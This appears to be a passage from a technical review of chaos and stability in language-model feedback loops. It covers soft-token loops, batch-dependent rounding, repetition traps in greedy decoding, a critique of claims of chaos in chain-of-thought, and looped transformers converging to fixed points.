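Jones's results partly pass this test. The amount of chaos varies greatly between models, and a mixture-of-experts model contracted where dense models of the same family were chaotic. But the results with random prompts suggest that chaos at some settings is a fairly generic outcome of this kind of feedback. Running untrained transformers in the same loop would help show whether the chaos depends on what the models learned or arises from the feedback itself.

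### A repeating text with a chaotic state

In many chaotic runs the text is irregular too. One run alternates unpredictably between paragraphs that begin "The question" and "The existence". In other runs, the most probable tokens repeat exactly while the state does not. Jones tested 1,400 temperatures along a line that passes through a region with a seven-step cycle. The loop was chaotic at 182 of them, and at 65 of those the text repeated exactly for all 2,000 measured steps.

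The strongest example uses a temperature of about 1.55 and a steering vector made from hostile sentences, and its largest Lyapunov exponent is 0.091 per step. The most probable tokens are always "I", "!", "Yes", "heels", a double line break, "pee" and another double line break, in that order. The hidden states form seven separate groups, one for each position in this sequence, and the loop visits them in a fixed order. In the last group, the double line break is always the most probable token, but its probability varies between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

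If the output is the most probable token, a seven-state automaton faithfully describes the recorded run, because each group leads to exactly one other group and has exactly one most probable token. If the output is the full set of probabilities, and they really never settle into a repeating pattern, no finite automaton is faithful. The earlier parity network with irrelevant chaotic units also combined chaos with a small automaton, but those units could be deleted without affecting anything else, whereas here the varying probabilities determine the next input.

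At a growth rate of 0.091 per step, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ would take about 400 steps, or 58 repetitions of the text, to reach order one. In this run it would stop growing somewhat earlier, once it was as large as a group. Two runs that differ only in rounding would therefore end up with unrelated probabilities within their groups but still write identical text.

A better short description combines the position in the seven-token text with one number, the probability of the final double line break. Jones plotted this probability in each repetition against its value in the next, and the points fell on a smooth curve with one hump. A map fitted to this curve has an exponent of 0.647 per repetition, compared with 0.636 for the full model. The description replaces a vector of 896 numbers, but it can't be used to predict far ahead, because errors nearly double with each repetition. Someone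 who knew the probability to within 1% of its range could predict about seven repetitions ahead.

Text can also repeat for a long time and then stop. At one temperature, the "is it" cycle disappears when the steering strength passes 0.0628. Just beyond this point the state still moves very slowly near the old cycle, much as it does near the slow points in sentiment networks. After every two steps, the distance u from the old cycle along the slow direction changes approximately by

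u → u + aε + bu²

where ε is how far the steering strength is past the critical value. Jones calculated a and b from the model's derivatives, without fitting them to any trajectory. For four values of ε, the formula predicted that crossing the slow region would take 144, 71, 34 and 14 of these double steps, and the model took exactly that many. In later tests at four other points where a cycle disappears, 42 of 48 predictions were within one iteration.

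At ε = 0.00001, a freely running loop stays near the old cycle for 40 to 70 repetitions, leaves, and later returns. A two-state automaton extracted from the first 50 tokens of such a stretch would look perfect, but one can use the derivatives to estimate when it will fail.

### Changing only the batch

A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on which requests it processes together, and this changes the rounding errors. Jones ran 192 chaotic loops and 192 periodic ones twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how they were grouped into batches. The text differed between the two runs during the last 500 of 1,500 steps in 173 of the chaotic loops, but in only 7 of the periodic ones. When the batches had the same shape, the runs were identical to the last bit.

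The states moved more than 1% apart in 190 of the chaotic loops, so in at least 17 the states separated even though the final text still matched. The periodic loops' advantage depends on high precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, almost all loops of both kinds separated within one or two steps.

To test whether such differences affect answers, Jones ran Qwen2.5-7B on 256 grade-school math problems in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8.

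| How the model reasons | Answers that changed with the batch |
|---|---|
| Soft Thinking | 21% |
| Soft Thinking, with the same recorded soft tokens in both runs | 6% |
| Soft Thinking procedure, feeding back only the top token | 17.6% |
| Ordinary greedy reasoning | 2.3% |

The first two rows show that feedback carries rounding differences into the answers. But feeding back a single token gave nearly the same result as feeding back the average, so the continuous state can't be the main cause. Accuracy was also only 22% to 30% in the Soft Thinking runs, compared with 89% for ordinary greedy reasoning.

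Three stronger reasoning models also changed many answers, but nearly always on problems where at least one run reached a length limit. When both runs finished within the limits, the batch changed only 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers, so a chaotic loop doesn't imply unreliable answers.

### Repetition loops in ordinary text

Jones's results don't transfer directly to ordinary text generation, which picks discrete tokens and reads a growing context. As Farid points out, the state in this case is the entire text so far, so it gets larger at every step and never returns to an earlier value. A claim that generated text has entered a loop or an attractor is therefore a claim about its most recent tokens.

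A longer context doesn't necessarily remove chaos. Jones fed Qwen2.5-7B its last 8 or 16 soft tokens instead of one and found chaos at more than four in five of the temperatures tested, up from one in three. But the context still had a fixed length, and the model never picked a token.

Ordinary generated text often becomes repetitive. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M each ended up repeating a passage for 37 of 40 prompts. The repeated passages had a median length of 22 or 23 tokens. Farid compares this repetition to a particle trapped in a well, with random sampling as the noise that lets it escape. The depth of the well is the gap Δ between the scores of the repeated token and its closest competitor. At temperature T, the odds of sampling the competitor instead are e^(−Δ/T).

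Each repetition raises the probability the model assigns to repeating the passage again. For each repetition, the table gives the smallest gap, taking the median over GPT-2's loops. The last column gives the chance of sampling the competitor at that point when T = 0.5, ignoring all other tokens.

| Repetition | Smallest gap | Chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 33% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.9% |
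| 20th | 3.63 | 0.07% |

In most loops the gap levels off, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2, so sampling would eventually end them. The longer the text, the lower the temperature needed to escape. A GPT-2 loop has an even chance of surviving one repetition at a temperature of 0.67, and 1,024 repetitions at 0.40.

An automaton with one state per token describes such a loop exactly under greedy decoding, but it leaves out the gap, which determines how long the loop lasts when the model samples. It also represents the second and twentieth repetitions the same way, even though the model is hundreds of times less likely to leave the loop at the twentieth.

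A model can also get stuck without repeating itself exactly. Farid gave 18 math problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. At a temperature of 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. No sequence of tokens repeated, so an automaton built from the tokens would not capture this pattern unless it treated paraphrases as the same state.

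### The claim of chaos in chain-of-thought reasoning

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) make the stronger claim that ordinary generation also shows the hallmarks of chaos, specifically in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. They made tiny changes to the prompt's embeddings in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, generated text with greedy decoding, and compared the model's hidden states across runs.

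In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced the same tokens at first. During this phase, the distance between their hidden states could shrink, which gave a negative exponent. Eventually the runs produced different tokens, and the distance quickly rose to its maximum.

Chaos requires small differences to grow exponentially on average, and these differences did not. Exponential curves fit the data poorly, and Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that the discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent. A system without chaos can show the same pattern. Suppose a program halves a number 20 times and then prints one of two stories, depending on the number's sign. Two runs that start just above and just below zero get closer for 20 steps and then print different stories.

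Their experiment with a limited attention window is also evidence against chaos. When the window covered only a moderate number of recent tokens, the two runs often never diverged. Both had written the same tokens by the time the changed prompt left the window, so their inputs were then identical. With a long window, the changed prompt stays in the input and affects every step. The runs can then diverge whenever two tokens have nearly equal scores, even if the model doesn't amplify differences from one step to the next.

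Jaca and colleagues also found that the attention and feed-forward parts of the model can each stretch small differences. But a system can stretch differences at every step and still be stable if later steps shrink the directions that earlier steps stretched. In one of Jones's stable eight-step cycles, every step stretches some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21, yet the eight steps together shrink all directions.

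Jaca and colleagues' remaining evidence is indirect. Plots that mark when a hidden state comes close to an earlier one contain many short diagonal lines, as they do for some chaotic systems, but text that reuses phrases would also produce such lines. The estimated dimension of the trajectories depends on the distance measure, and Jaca and colleagues treat it only as a sign of structure.

The experiments show that a tiny change in the prompt can lead to a completely different chain of thought. This sensitivity makes results harder to reproduce, whether or not it counts as chaos. According to Farid, nobody has yet measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation.

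### Transformers that loop in depth

The looped transformers described earlier also feed back continuous vectors, but they don't convert the vectors into probabilities on each pass, so competition between tokens can't amplify differences as it does in the soft-token loop. Jones examined one such model, Huginn, and found convergence and an oscillating instability, but no chaos.

Huginn is one of the three models that settled in Blayney and colleagues' experiments. They report that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point. Different tokens in the same text settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that later tokens in Huginn can settle before earlier ones, and that a token's position correlates only weakly (0.14) with the number of passes it needs.

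Designers usually want the model to settle. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a stable fixed point as the end of reasoning, because further passes no longer change the result. Blayney and colleagues found preliminary support for this in a controlled comparison, where unstable models failed when run for more passes than in training.

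A model that settles to a fixed point can't necessarily be described by a small automaton, because different texts can lead to different fixed points. Knowing that the vectors stop moving helps in deciding how many passes to run, but it doesn't show what the vectors represent.

*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* suggests that the motion of the remaining tokens, if it isn't part of the computation, may be a leftover oscillation that dies away slowly after the rest of the state has settled. Removing the oscillation and checking whether the answers change would help test this. One recurrent reasoning model already uses damping to suppress oscillations around its solutions.
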